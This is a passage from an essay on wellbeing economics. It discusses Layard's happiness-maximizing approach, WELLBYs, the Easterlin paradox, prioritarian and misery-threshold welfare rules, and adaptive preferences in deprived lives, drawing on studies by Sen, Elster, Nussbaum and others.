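Philosophers' examples tend to be strange, and Layard could answer that in ordinary life people do want happiness above all. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested something close to this by giving survey respondents pairs of options, such as a job with higher pay and less sleep or one with lower pay and more sleep. Respondents said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. Some also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, including health, family happiness, social status, control over their lives and sense of purpose.

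People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, and their own happiness was the strongest predictor of their choices. Adding the other eleven aspects to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained only from 0.38 to 0.41.

A defender of Layard can read the small increase as near-vindication, since almost everything else people care about seems to matter to them through happiness. It can also be explained by the overlap between happiness and the other aspects. If the job that is better for Anna's happiness is nearly always better for her family and her health too, happiness alone will predict her choices, even if she is mainly thinking of her family. The other eleven aspects would then add little to the prediction, however much she cared about them. In some cases, people would systematically choose the option they expected to make them less happy, and family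 happiness, control, purpose and status helped to explain those choices. Respondents may also have decided first and then told themselves that their choice would make them happy. All twelve aspects together left most of the variation unexplained.

Making people give up one thing for another is more revealing. Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a life high in happiness but low in one of income, physical health, family, career success or education, and a life with the opposite combination. People generally chose the happier life, but many preferred the healthier one.

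This poses a problem for the claim that health is good only because of how it makes people feel. Layard could reply that respondents found it hard to imagine being ill and happy for a lifetime, and tacitly assumed that the healthy life would be happier. The survey can't rule that out. Together, the two studies suggest that happiness is what most people care about most, but that a government pursuing only happiness would sometimes override what people say they want.

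### Letting citizens set the weights

Even if governments need a common measure, it can combine happiness with other things, as long as someone decides how much each one counts. In *National Well-being Policy and a Weighted Approach to Human Feelings* (2015), Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the British civil service, and the economist Andrew Oswald ask how to use the answers to the four ONS questions. They propose that citizens decide the weights.

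They assume that national wellbeing depends on all four in some unknown way. Nobody can write down the full formula, but for small changes any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the change in wellbeing is approximately

K × (wₛΔs + wₕΔh + wᵥΔv − wₐΔa)

where Δs, Δh, Δv and Δa are the changes in the average answers on satisfaction, happiness, worthwhileness and anxiety. Each w is the weight that society puts on one more point of that answer, and K is a constant that converts the reported scores into underlying feelings. Regular surveys supply the changes. To find the weights, O'Donnell and Oswald asked people to divide 100 points among the four questions according to how important each was for assessing how well a society is doing.

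They tried this on 76 economics students, 206 business students, 306 online workers and 52 professional economists. None of the four groups was meant to be representative. Every group gave each question a considerable share of the points. The students and the economists gave life satisfaction the highest average weight, and the online workers gave happiness the highest. All four groups gave anxiety the lowest weight, never more than 20 points.

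The weights could change a decision. Suppose citizens give satisfaction 30 points and anxiety 18. A scheme that pushes people towards more demanding jobs raises average satisfaction by 0.1 and average anxiety by 0.2. Under the wellbeing-per-pound rule, the scheme is a benefit because it produces WELLBYs. Under the weighted measure, it does harm because the gain from satisfaction is 3 (30 × 0.1) and the loss from anxiety is 3.6 (18 × 0.2).

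The method depends on some large assumptions, which O'Donnell and Oswald state openly. They treat the country as one representative citizen and suppose that people use the 0 to 10 scale the same way for every feeling. They also acknowledge that governments, through the schools, have already shaped what adults think a good life is. Respondents could distribute their points only among four kinds of feeling or judgement, so nobody could give 20 points to liberty or to health. But if citizens choose the weights, it is hard to see why they should choose them from so short a list. If the majority wanted liberty to count for something even when it left everyone's scores unchanged, a government committed to the method would have no good reason to refuse.

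### Counting everyone equally

Layard doesn't quite accept counting each person's happiness equally, though few people object to it. He thinks reducing misery is more important than making happy people happier, so he would maximize the sum of people's utilities with extra weight for those whose utility is low. This may well be right, but he needs a separate principle about who should have happiness to justify the extra weight. It can't follow from the value of happiness alone, since a point of happiness would then be worth the same whoever had it.

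Counting everyone's happiness equally also raises a problem about people in other countries. In his lecture, Layard says that people should promote the happiness of everyone in the world. A British government that took this literally would spend a great deal of its budget abroad. Doubling a person's income raises reported wellbeing by a similar amount in rich and poor countries, but doubling an income of £500 a year costs £500, while doubling an income of £30,000 costs sixty times as much. O'Donnell and Oswald ask whether a country really does not care about the wellbeing of those outside it, but they leave the question open. There may be good reasons for a government to put its own citizens first, such as the taxes they pay and the votes they cast. But these are reasons of loyalty or fair exchange, which Layard treats as means to happiness.

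### Does getting richer make a country happier?

If average income tracked happiness closely, governments could pursue economic growth without measuring happiness. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that growth seemed to add little to average happiness once a country had reached a fairly low level of income. In his only long series of data, from the United States, happiness rose and later fell, with little sign of a lasting trend.

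Layard explains this by comparison and habit. Layard writes a person's utility as

u = u(y − aȳ, h)

where y is her income, ȳ is average income, h is her hours of work and a measures how much other people's incomes bother her. If a is 0.7, a rise of £1,000 for Anna alone is worth £1,000 to her. If everyone gets the same rise, it is worth only £300. People therefore work too hard in a race that most of them can't win, which is also Layard's argument for taxing it. He adds that people get used to higher incomes, so the benefit of a pay rise shrinks with time. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter?*, conclude that other people's incomes do reduce happiness in advanced countries and that this helps to explain the flat trends. Unless a is close to 1, however, growth should still do some good.

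The usual reply to Easterlin is that happiness follows the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage increases have equal effects. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2024), in *The Easterlin paradox at 50*, used answers from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, on a scale from 0 to 10. They found that one unit of log income goes with 0.4 points of wellbeing. In symbols,

wellbeing = constant + 0.4 × ln(income)

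so doubling a person's income goes with 0.4 × 0.69, or slightly less than 0.3 points. (The draft list by Frijters and colleagues gives only half as much for the UK.) A country that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double its income. It would gain less than a third of a point in that time, which is easy to overlook on a graph, and if people also become stricter markers, as Prati and Senik believe Americans have, the gain might not appear at all.

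The blogger Scott Alexander discussed whether 0.3 points is a lot with a critic, Cassie Pritchard. She had quoted a finding that a fourfold difference in income affects momentary happiness less than a third as much as a headache does. Alexander answered that rich people are rich every day, so the proper comparison is with having a headache every day. This is Bentham's point about duration, and Alexander is surely right, since getting rid of even a third of a permanent headache would be worth a large sum.

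A better defence of the paradox is that the logarithmic relationship describes differences between people and countries at one time, not what happens as a country grows. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026), who worked with Easterlin, gives the modern form of the claim, which is that long-run growth in income and long-run growth in happiness are not significantly related across countries. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so he wants researchers to compare trends over at least ten years and preferably over a full business cycle. His example is Nigeria, where income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 but life satisfaction fell. The logarithmic relationship would imply a rise of about 0.6 points. India's satisfaction stagnated during rapid growth, and Brazil's rose only modestly while income more than doubled.

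O'Connor also argues that growth achieves little. On the largest estimate that he and Easterlin obtained, from data on up to 123 countries, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. But that effect is more than twice what the logarithmic relationship predicts. A country that grows by an extra 1 per cent a year for a century ends up about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, which, at 0.4 points per unit of log income, should raise happiness by only 0.4 points.

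The stronger evidence for the Easterlin paradox is that economic growth had no statistically significant relationship with life satisfaction in either 71 less-developed countries or the developed ones, analysed separately. But an insignificant estimate can hide a real effect if the effect is small and the data are noisy. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, a country that grew one percentage point faster than its neighbour for thirty years would gain about 0.12 points more in satisfaction, and average satisfaction can easily change by that much for other reasons.

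Someone who counts in WELLBYs can't dismiss an effect of this size. In a country of 60 million people, one extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years would produce about 13 million WELLBYs within the decade, compared with 10,000 from the hypothetical parks programme. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* likewise argues that small individual benefits add up to a very large total across a whole population and many years.

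The evidence for the paradox also depends on which countries and years are in the sample, so it can't support much confidence either way. Easterlin and O'Connor set aside 13 countries whose surveys began only after the fall of communism, because their data cover a recovery and not a full cycle. In his 2016 reply to critics, Easterlin said that mixing such short-term growth rates with long-term ones turns a flat relationship into a rising one. The exclusion is reasonable, but Founders Pledge, which advises donors, accepted it and still found that the paradox largely disappears if one more country counts as a transition economy, or if the data run to 2020 instead of 2019.

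Layard's recent work is less dismissive of growth than his earlier writing. In the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, he and his co-authors report that growth goes with rising wellbeing in poorer countries but not in rich ones. O'Connor would call the decade they studied too short to show a trend, and they admit that it is relatively short. Their result for rich countries also needs caution because they hold health and social support constant. If richer countries buy better hospitals that make people happier, holding health constant removes part of what the money achieved.

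None of these national comparisons can show that income causes happiness. A Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini comes closer, because lotteries give out money at random. They surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won. The effect showed no sign of fading, so people don't get completely used to money. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, so a government would value money more if it maximized life satisfaction than if it maximized good feelings. The study doesn't refute Easterlin, because a lottery winner becomes richer relative to her neighbours, while economic growth makes the neighbours richer too.

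As of 2026, economists agree that richer people and richer countries report higher wellbeing, but disagree about what long-run growth adds. Some now study when growth helps. According to O'Connor, studies have found that growth is more likely to accompany rising happiness where income inequality is not increasing and social trust is not declining.

Layard's case against using income as a substitute for happiness holds even if growth makes everyone happier. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, an extra £1,000 adds about ten times as much happiness for someone on £10,000 a year as for someone on £100,000. GDP counts both gains equally, which makes it a bad measure of welfare.

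Layard takes a risk in relying on the flat trend. During the decades when Americans became much richer without reporting more happiness, public health, education and safety regulation also improved greatly. If flat scores show that growth was futile, they seem to show that those improvements were futile too. Easterlin answered that full employment and welfare provision do raise happiness, and O'Connor notes that most countries in their data became happier over long periods, so lasting gains are possible. Layard could also say that people's use of the scale has shifted, but then the flat trend would not be evidence against growth.

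### Better than GDP or guesswork

Advocates who accept many of these objections can still defend life satisfaction as better than the alternatives. Frijters and colleagues say that a measure doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as it captures a large part of what it is supposed to measure and moves policy in the right direction. Layard complains that policy-makers rely far too much on imagining how they would feel in someone else's situation, when they could study how people in that situation actually feel. He expects such evidence to change priorities, because people adapt partly to poverty but not, in his view, to mental illness.

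The comparative defence is a persuasive case for consulting the surveys. Life satisfaction easily improves on GDP, which even the United Nations guidelines on national accounts warn against treating as a measure of wellbeing, and officials' guesses about other people's lives are often bad. But a government could instead use a dashboard of indicators, citizens' weights, or, as the British Treasury does, WELLBYs alongside other evidence. Each of these would also improve on GDP, and the comparative defence gives no reason to prefer a single total to any of them.

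The quality-adjusted life year is a weaker precedent than it looks for the same reason. The health officials who adopted this rough measure already agreed that medicine should improve health, so they could tell whether a revision made the measure better. There is no such agreement that governments exist to raise life satisfaction. Survey evidence on compulsory schooling may well predict how pupils will rate their lives better than GDP or a minister's memories of her own school. But the minister would still need another argument to justify letting pupils leave a year early to avoid a loss of 0.03 points in life satisfaction.

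## Whether to raise the average or reduce misery first

Layard wants to give extra weight to people whose wellbeing is low, but he leaves open how much. A government that ranks policies by wellbeing has to choose a weight, because it needs a rule for combining everyone's wellbeing into one number, called a social welfare function. Two governments could agree on the effects of every policy and still fund different ones because they combine people's wellbeing differently.

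### Five ways of adding people up

Let wᵢ be the wellbeing of person i in a population of n people. Bentham's rule is the plain sum:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If the number of people is fixed, maximizing total happiness is the same as maximizing average happiness. A one-point gain counts equally whether it takes someone from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9.

Prioritarians think that a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it. They maximize

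W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g rises with wellbeing, but more slowly the higher wellbeing already is. If g is the square root, a step from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 and a step from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. A cruder version counts gains double for anyone who starts below a certain score.

A government could instead pick a threshold z and try to minimize the number of people below it:

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ, where mᵢ is 1 if wᵢ < z and 0 otherwise

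*Cost-Effectiveness and Policy Choice*, a chapter of Layard's textbook with De Neve, suggests life satisfaction below 6 as a definition of misery.

Misery can also mean time spent feeling bad. Kahneman and Krueger's U-index (U for "unpleasant") uses day-reconstruction diaries. An episode of the day is unpleasant if the strongest negative feeling in it was stronger than the strongest positive one. If person i reports on hᵢ hours, of which uᵢ were unpleasant, then

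U = (u₁/h₁ + u₂/h₂ + … + uₙ/hₙ) ÷ n

and the government tries to make U as small as possible. If Anna is awake for 16 hours and spends two of them in a miserable commute and a row with her boss, her share is 0.125. It doesn't matter how she spaces the numbers on the scale, provided she uses the same spacing for good and bad feelings, so the U-index avoids some of the trouble over cardinality. But it treats an hour of mild irritation like an hour of agony. Frijters and colleagues mention the average share as a possible measure of social welfare, but they point out that collecting the diaries would take a great deal of work.

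The most extreme rule looks only at the worst-off person:

W = the lowest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Economists usually trace this rule to Rawls, though he applied it to goods such as income and wealth, not to happiness.

The three invented programmes show how much the choice matters. Applying a threshold requires individual answers, not averages, so suppose that 10,000 park users move from 7 to 8. All the therapy patients start at 4, and half reach 5. In the job scheme, half the people start at 5 and half at 6, and 2,300 of those at 5 reach 6. These figures match the original averages.

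| Rule | Parks | Therapy | Job scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (WELLBYs) | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,900 |
| Double weight for those who start below 5 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,900 |
| Square root | 1,827 | 1,889 | 1,473 |
| Years of misery avoided, threshold 6 | 0 | 0 | 6,900 |
| Years of misery avoided, threshold 5 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |

The government funds the parks under the plain sum, therapy under either prioritarian rule, and the job scheme if it counts the people below 6. If it counts those below 5 instead, it funds therapy. If it looks only at the worst-off person, all three programmes count as worthless, because in any sizeable country someone outside them will be at 0. Calculating the U-index requires diaries, but the job scheme would probably do badly on it, since unemployment seems to have little effect on people's daily mood.

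Therapy ranks above parks if the government gives its patients' gains a weight above 1.25. If the government also believes that one point on the scale represents a larger difference in happiness near 4 than near 7.5, it would have to multiply this weight by an adjustment for that difference.

### Why misery might come first

Karl Popper gave the classic argument for reducing misery first in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought we have a direct moral duty to help people who are suffering, but no similar duty to make people who are doing well happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can make up for another person's pain. The parks example shows the appeal of his view, since it is hard to tell 4,000 depressed people that they will go without treatment so that 10,000 contented people can be slightly happier.

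Popper also argued that people disagree about what an ideal life would be, but most agree that hunger, pain and despair are bad, so a government that fights these evils can expect wider political support and needs to take fewer sides about the good life. This is a good reason for the state to be more cautious about promoting happiness than about relieving suffering. But the argument fits severe pain and depression much better than a mediocre score, so it doesn't obviously support counting people below 6. Someone may rate her life a 5 because she never became a musician, yet feel cheerful from day to day.

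In *The misery equation*, Dolan (2024) calls reducing misery one of the main aims of government. He recommends a sum of WELLBYs that gives extra weight to people with the worst life experiences or the shortest life expectancies, rather than a count of the miserable. Including life expectancy raises the question of whether the worst off are people who are doing badly now or people whose lives go badly as a whole. A widow of 80 who answers 4 after six happy decades might be worse off than a man of 30 who has always answered 5 if only the present counts, but much better off if their whole lives do.

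Another problem with maximizing total happiness is that people may differ in their capacity for it. Robbins's Brahmin claimed to have ten times an untouchable's capacity for happiness. If he were right, a government that maximized the total would have to favour him, since each rupee would produce ten times as much happiness in his hands. According to The Economist's *The joyless or the jobless* (2010), the economist Ravi Kanbur retells the story and concludes that governments should tax the millionaire for the sake of the pauper, however great the millionaire's capacity for happiness.

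Maximizing the sum of happiness scores puts people at a disadvantage if they gain less happiness than others from the same help. If a person with chronic pain gains half as much from a park as her healthy neighbour, a government maximizing the sum has a reason to build the park near the neighbour. Survey scores partly hide this problem, because nobody can answer more than 10.

Extra weight for the worse off helps, but it can't fully satisfy Kanbur's judgement. If the Brahmin gains ten points for every one the other man gains, doubling the other man's weight is not enough. "However great" requires an unlimited weight, which leads back to maximizing only the happiness of the worst off. Even that rule would fail if the millionaire were depressed and the pauper cheerful, because the government would have to tax the pauper to help the millionaire. Kanbur's judgement seems to be about the fair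 distribution of money, and it's doubtful that any function of happiness alone can capture it.

### What a misery rule leaves out

An obvious defect of thresholds is that they can favor a small gain near the line over a larger gain further below it. Suppose that the line is at 6, Ben is at 5 and Chloe is at 1. Raising Ben by one point takes a person out of misery. Raising Chloe by four points, to 5, takes nobody out, so an official who wants the count to fall will help Ben rather than Chloe. Gains above the line don't change the count either. Worse, neither do losses there as long as nobody falls below the line, so a policy could reduce every 9 in the country to a 6 without affecting the count.

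One fix is to add up how far people fall below the line, as economists do with poverty. For each person below 6, the shortfall is 6 − wᵢ. Therapy then removes 8,000 points of shortfall and the job scheme removes 6,900. Chloe's four points count four times as much as Ben's one. This measure gives no weight to gains above the line.

Putting misery first also faces an objection that the philosopher R. N. Smart raised against Popper in 1958. If all that matters is to minimize suffering, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do so. Counting miserable people creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because a suicide prevention service that keeps people alive at a score of 3 increases the count. Adding up everyone's happiness would instead treat those extra years as a benefit, at least if 3 is above the point at which life is no better than not living.

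Prioritarianism avoids most of this, since it counts gains at every level but gives more weight to those lower down. The best argument against it involves a choice that affects only one person. Suppose Anna can choose between a treatment that will certainly leave her at 5 and one that is equally likely to leave her at 2 or 9. The second has the higher average, 5.5, so she has reason to take it if the scores really measure how good each outcome is for her. But a prioritarian official who applies the square root to each possible outcome would choose the first, because the square root of 5 is 2.24 and the average of the square roots of 2 and 9 is only 2.21. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have argued from cases like this that extra weight is hard to justify when nobody else's claims are at stake. An official could reply that public policy nearly always involves other people's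 claims. That seems right, so a moderate extra weight looks more defensible than either the plain sum or a threshold.

### Whether misery has different causes

The choice of rule would matter less if the same policies were best for both aims. Clark, Flèche and colleagues (2017), in *The Key Determinants of Happiness and Misery*, looked for differences between what predicts life satisfaction and what predicts misery, using five surveys from the United States, Australia, Britain and Indonesia. The paper, whose work also went into their 2018 book *The Origins of Happiness*, first relates life satisfaction to income, education, employment, having a partner, and physical and mental health, all considered together. It then repeats the analysis for misery, defined as satisfaction near the bottom of the scale. On the 0 to 10 scale, the cut-off was 5 or below in Australia but 4 or below in one of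 the British surveys, the same one-point difference that moved £6 million in the invented example.

They found the two sets of results remarkably similar, and concluded that nothing on their list mattered more at the bottom of the scale than higher up. In the British household panel, the coefficient for income was 0.09 for satisfaction and 0.07 for misery (ignoring the signs). The similarity is less complete than they suggest. Among Americans, having a partner predicted satisfaction much better than mental illness did, at 0.34 against 0.21, but the two predicted misery equally well, at 0.19 each. We should also expect some similarity when one outcome is just a coarser version of the other. And even if the same broad areas of life matter for both, particular programmes in those areas can reach very different people.

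Frijters and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of the explained variation in satisfaction in Britain to depression and anxiety, a figure that comes from the same research. To calculate such a share, the researchers put every variable on a common scale, estimate how strongly each is associated with satisfaction while holding the others constant, and square the result. All the factors together explain only 19 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, so the 46 per cent amounts at face value to about 9 per cent of the total. The list of factors omits genes, personality and passing events such as the weather, among other things.

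These shares don't measure causal effects. An unhappy childhood or an anxious temperament could cause both depression and low satisfaction, in which case curing the depression would raise satisfaction by less than the figures imply. A share also depends on how common a problem is, not just on how badly it affects each person who has it. Unemployed Americans were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be in misery than otherwise similar people, and poor Americans were 5.5 points more likely. But 4 per cent of the sample were unemployed and 31 per cent were poor. If these were causal effects, abolishing unemployment would reduce the share of Americans in misery by 0.3 percentage points, and abolishing poverty would reduce it by 1.7. Abolishing depression and anxiety would reduce it by 2.35 points, out of a total of 5.6.

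Depression and low satisfaction also overlap by definition. Doctors diagnose depression partly by asking whether patients feel hopeless or have stopped enjoying things, and someone who says yes is unlikely to report high satisfaction. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the danger of measuring the same thing twice and try to count only illness that a doctor has diagnosed or treated. In the British household panel, however, they had to use a questionnaire about symptoms from the year before, and the coefficient was 0.32. In the other British survey, which asked whether people had seen a doctor about emotional problems in the past year, it was 0.11. The surveys also differ in other ways, such as respondents' ages, but a gap this large suggests that the estimated importance of mental illness depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

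### What the money buys

The shares also don't measure value for money, since a major cause of misery may be very expensive to remove. Clark and colleagues roughly estimated what Britain would have to spend each year to have one fewer person in misery: £10,000 for treating depression and anxiety, £30,000 for helping unemployed people into work, £100,000 for physical health care and £180,000 for raising people above the poverty line. Redistribution costs the most partly because relatively few people in misery are poor. Layard later called the comparison "very crude". Because it relies on a headcount of people in misery, it also treats money that takes a poor family from 2 to 4 as wasted.

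*Value for money*, a 2024 report by Frayman, Krekel, Layard and colleagues, goes further. It converts the wellbeing effects of many British policies into pounds and divides them by the net cost to the government. In the main results, given in LSE's *Public spending must be justified by its wellbeing-to-cost ratio* (2024), psychological therapy comes first because the researchers estimate that it pays for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Apprenticeships return 14 times their cost and extra police more than 10 times. The average road scheme returns 3 times its cost, and the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel east of London, only 1.5. In a summary of the research, Frayman and colleagues put the winter fuel allowance, which helps pensioners with their heating bills, at 1, which makes it one of the most expensive ways to buy wellbeing. Happier Lives Institute's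 *What is a WELLBY?*, which draws partly on the same research, puts the allowance's cost at more than $100,000 per WELLBY.

These ratios can mislead someone who puts misery first. Employment support for people with severe mental illness has a ratio of only 1.7, which makes it look worse than the average road. If all its benefits went to people whose gains should count double, the ratio would be 3.4 and it would look better. In their own textbook, Layard and De Neve object to converting wellbeing into money partly because the conversion hides how happy each person was to begin with, so nobody can give the miserable extra weight. The ratios would be more useful if each came with the average starting wellbeing score of the people who benefit.

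### Who should set the weight

Layard suggests two ways to favour the miserable without first agreeing on a formula. Officials can try several weights and report whether the ranking changes (sensitivity analysis). In the invented example, they would tell the minister that therapy ranks above parks at any weight above 1.25, and she could decide whether a depressed person's point is worth that much more. Officials can also look for new policies mainly in the areas of life that cause the most misery. Layard cites New Zealand, whose 2019 budget directed new spending to mental health, child poverty and domestic violence, among other things. The second method is easier, but it can give the miserable a very large weight without anyone stating it. If nobody looks for policies that help contented people, the minister never considers the parks or decides how much more the therapy patients should count.

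The textbook predicts that most people would want to favour the least happy. It calls a representative survey of how much they would do so a high priority for future research, so the prediction is still largely a guess. O'Donnell and Oswald asked people to divide 100 points among kinds of feeling, not between happier and unhappier people.

A survey on how much extra weight to give the unhappy would be hard to interpret. Researchers might ask whether it is better to raise one person from 3 to 4 or two people from 7 to 8. Someone who chooses the first may believe that the worse-off person has a stronger claim. But she may instead be adding up happiness, as Bentham did, and think that going from 3 to 4 is a bigger improvement than the other two gains combined. Researchers would have to ask how large she thinks each step is before they could work out how much extra weight she wants to give the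 worse-off person.

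## Adaptation, low aspirations and satisfaction in deprived lives

Giving extra weight to the worse off helps only people whose scores are low, so a deprived person who says she is satisfied gets no extra weight. A policy that improves her life may also produce few WELLBYs, because she was already satisfied.

Such an answer can have two quite different histories. Rosa lost the use of her legs in a crash. Her score dropped from 7 to 4, but over three years she changed jobs, made new friends and stopped waking up to the thought of the accident, and she now answers 7 again. Meena left school at nine, eats after her husband and sons have finished, and has never expected anything else. She also answers 7. Rosa has adapted, in the sense that her feelings recovered after a change. Meena has low aspirations, because a deprived life has taught her what to want. (Either woman may also have changed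 what she means by a 7, but that is a fault in the measurement, not in what she feels or wants.)

Meena's answer is a bad guide to policy. People's ratings of their lives are worth trusting because people judge by their own standards, but Meena's standards come from the deprivation that a good policy would remove. Officials who take her 7 at face value will conclude that society owes little to women it has taught to have low expectations. Rosa's answer is more trustworthy because she does feel well, and the only doubt is whether feeling well is all that matters to her. In practice, both processes can occur in the same person, and Rosa may also have stopped caring about mountains because she can no longer climb them.

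### Sen, Elster and Nussbaum on adapted wants

Amartya Sen made the objection famous in the 1980s. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he argues that measures of happiness and of satisfied desire both neglect people's physical condition. A man who is hungry, ill and badly housed can score well on either if he has learned to want only what he can get. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen's examples include beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives, who learn to enjoy small comforts because they have to keep going. He criticizes observers who conclude that people who bear a loss cheerfully have not lost much, but he doesn't blame the people themselves for adapting.

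Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. He reports that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6 per cent and zero. The data probably come from Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), since the place, year and institute match.

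Subtracting one pair of figures from the other shows that 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows called themselves ill, so almost the whole difference is in the vaguer category, where people have to decide for themselves how much health to expect. This fits Sen's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the answers alone can't show that the widows were less healthy than they said. Sen relied on other evidence that women in Bengal were worse fed and cared for than men. A figure of exactly zero is also suspicious. Interviewers may have put the question differently to women, or relatives may have answered for them.

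Sen later found a stronger case by comparing Indian states. People in Kerala report far more illness than people in Bihar, yet they live much longer. The death rates show that Bihar's answers are the misleading ones. But people in Kerala also have more schooling and see doctors more often, so the difference in reported illness may be due to knowledge of disease rather than aspirations. Both of Sen's cases also concern health, and people who are unaware of an illness may still know that they are unhappy.

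The philosopher Jon Elster described the mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that this preference can't justify keeping the grapes from the fox, because he formed it only when he couldn't have them. Someone who counts only satisfied preferences would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster distinguishes the fox from a Buddhist monk who deliberately trains himself to have few desires, and from a woman who has lived in both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the country. The monk chose his wants and the woman has tried the alternative, but the fox's wants changed without his noticing. The fox will probably find that he likes grapes after all if they come within reach, while the woman will stay in the country even if she is able to move to the city.

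Martha Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that many deprived people, unlike the fox with the grapes, never wanted what they lack. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as wrong. Nussbaum also denies that every adjusted want is suspect. Children give up the wish to fly like birds, and nobody thinks the worse of their later contentment. She says that distinguishing these children from the women requires a view of what every person should be able to do and be, such as eating properly, going to school and having a say in politics. This is a better test than Elster's for someone like Meena, but it requires someone else to decide which of her missing wants are a loss.

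A government that maximizes satisfaction would struggle to justify programmes like the one in Andhra Pradesh. If a programme leads 1,000 women to resent having no clean water, and their satisfaction drops from 6 to 5 for three years, the loss is 3,000 WELLBYs. The programme can make up for that loss only if the women's anger leads to a water supply and their scores rise later. In *Happiness and public choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) mention that people may see some virtue in unhappiness if they think discontent is the only way to overcome social ills.

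People who stay silent may still want better lives. The economist Bina Agarwal argued against Sen that women who comply with unfair treatment at home often understand their own interests perfectly well but have nowhere else to go. If Meena is privately furious but rates her satisfaction at 7 because her mother-in-law is listening, her wants have not adapted, and a private interview might be enough to get a truthful answer.

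### What people get used to and what they don't

A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues compared small groups of accident victims, lottery winners and other people at a single point in time. The disabled people in the study were significantly less satisfied than the comparison group, as Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* Yet the popular claim that people get used to almost anything, including paralysis, usually rests on this study.

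Their own study followed people in a large British survey from 1996 to 2004. It counted people as disabled if they were too ill or impaired to work, and as severely disabled if they were also unable to do one or more everyday tasks, such as climbing stairs or dressing. Among the 61 people with at least five consecutive years of answers around the start of a disability, life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.8 the year before, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

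The main estimates compare each person with herself at other times and hold income and other circumstances constant. They add up three effects, namely being disabled now, having been disabled for the past three years, and the combination of the two. For a moderate disability,

effect when it begins = −0.407

effect after three years = −0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196

so about half of the loss has disappeared. For a severe disability the loss shrinks from 0.600 to 0.406, or by about a third.

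These percentages depend on the sample and the model. Among people who stayed in the survey throughout, recovery from moderate disability was close to complete, and recovery from severe disability was over 60 per cent. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a model that also compares different people, they found no adaptation. The psychologist Richard Lucas, using the same surveys and a similar model, found essentially none. The model that compares people only with themselves over time seems preferable, because those who became disabled were less satisfied than average even before, and a comparison between people may wrongly attribute part of that gap to the disability. But the results vary too much to rely on any single figure. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, say that people recover almost fully from a moderate disability within two years, a much stronger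 claim than the main estimate supports.

Unemployment is different, because most studies that follow the same people over time find that those who remain out of work are about as dissatisfied after several years as at the start. An older British study found some sign that the long-term unemployed minded it less, but it compared different people at one point in time, and people who mind unemployment less may stay unemployed longer.

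Poverty in a rich country also seems to keep lowering people's life satisfaction. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. Someone just under this poverty line scored 0.14 points lower on the 0 to 10 scale than the same person when not poor, and someone whose income was half the poverty line scored 0.35 points lower. They found little evidence that the effect faded the longer people stayed poor. Earlier research on the same survey had found complete adaptation to changes in income within four years, but probably few of those changes were falls into poverty.

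The German result, sometimes treated as a refutation of Sen, is evidence against the idea that poor people in general come to accept their poverty. But it tests whether people like Rosa recover, not whether people like Meena have low aspirations. The method compares a person's poor years with her better ones. Someone who has been poor since birth has no better years, so the comparison can't show whether she has always asked little of life. Germans who fall into poverty have also known something better and can see it all around them.

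An experiment in Latin America studied people closer to those Sen had in mind, although it looked at an improvement in their lives instead of a setback. The charity TECHO builds prefabricated houses for families in slums, many of whom live on dirt floors under cardboard and tin. Each house is a single room of 18 square metres with no kitchen, bathroom or running water, but it is raised off the ground and keeps out the rain. TECHO couldn't supply everyone, so it chose recipients by lottery. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay.

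In settlements where the houses had been up for 16 months on average, the offer of a house raised the share of people satisfied with their quality of life by roughly 20 percentage points. In settlements where they had been up for 24 months, the gain was about 12 points, or 60 per cent, smaller. The gains in satisfaction with floors, walls and roofs shrank by 41 to 55 per cent. Families offered a house were still more satisfied than those who lost the lottery for one.

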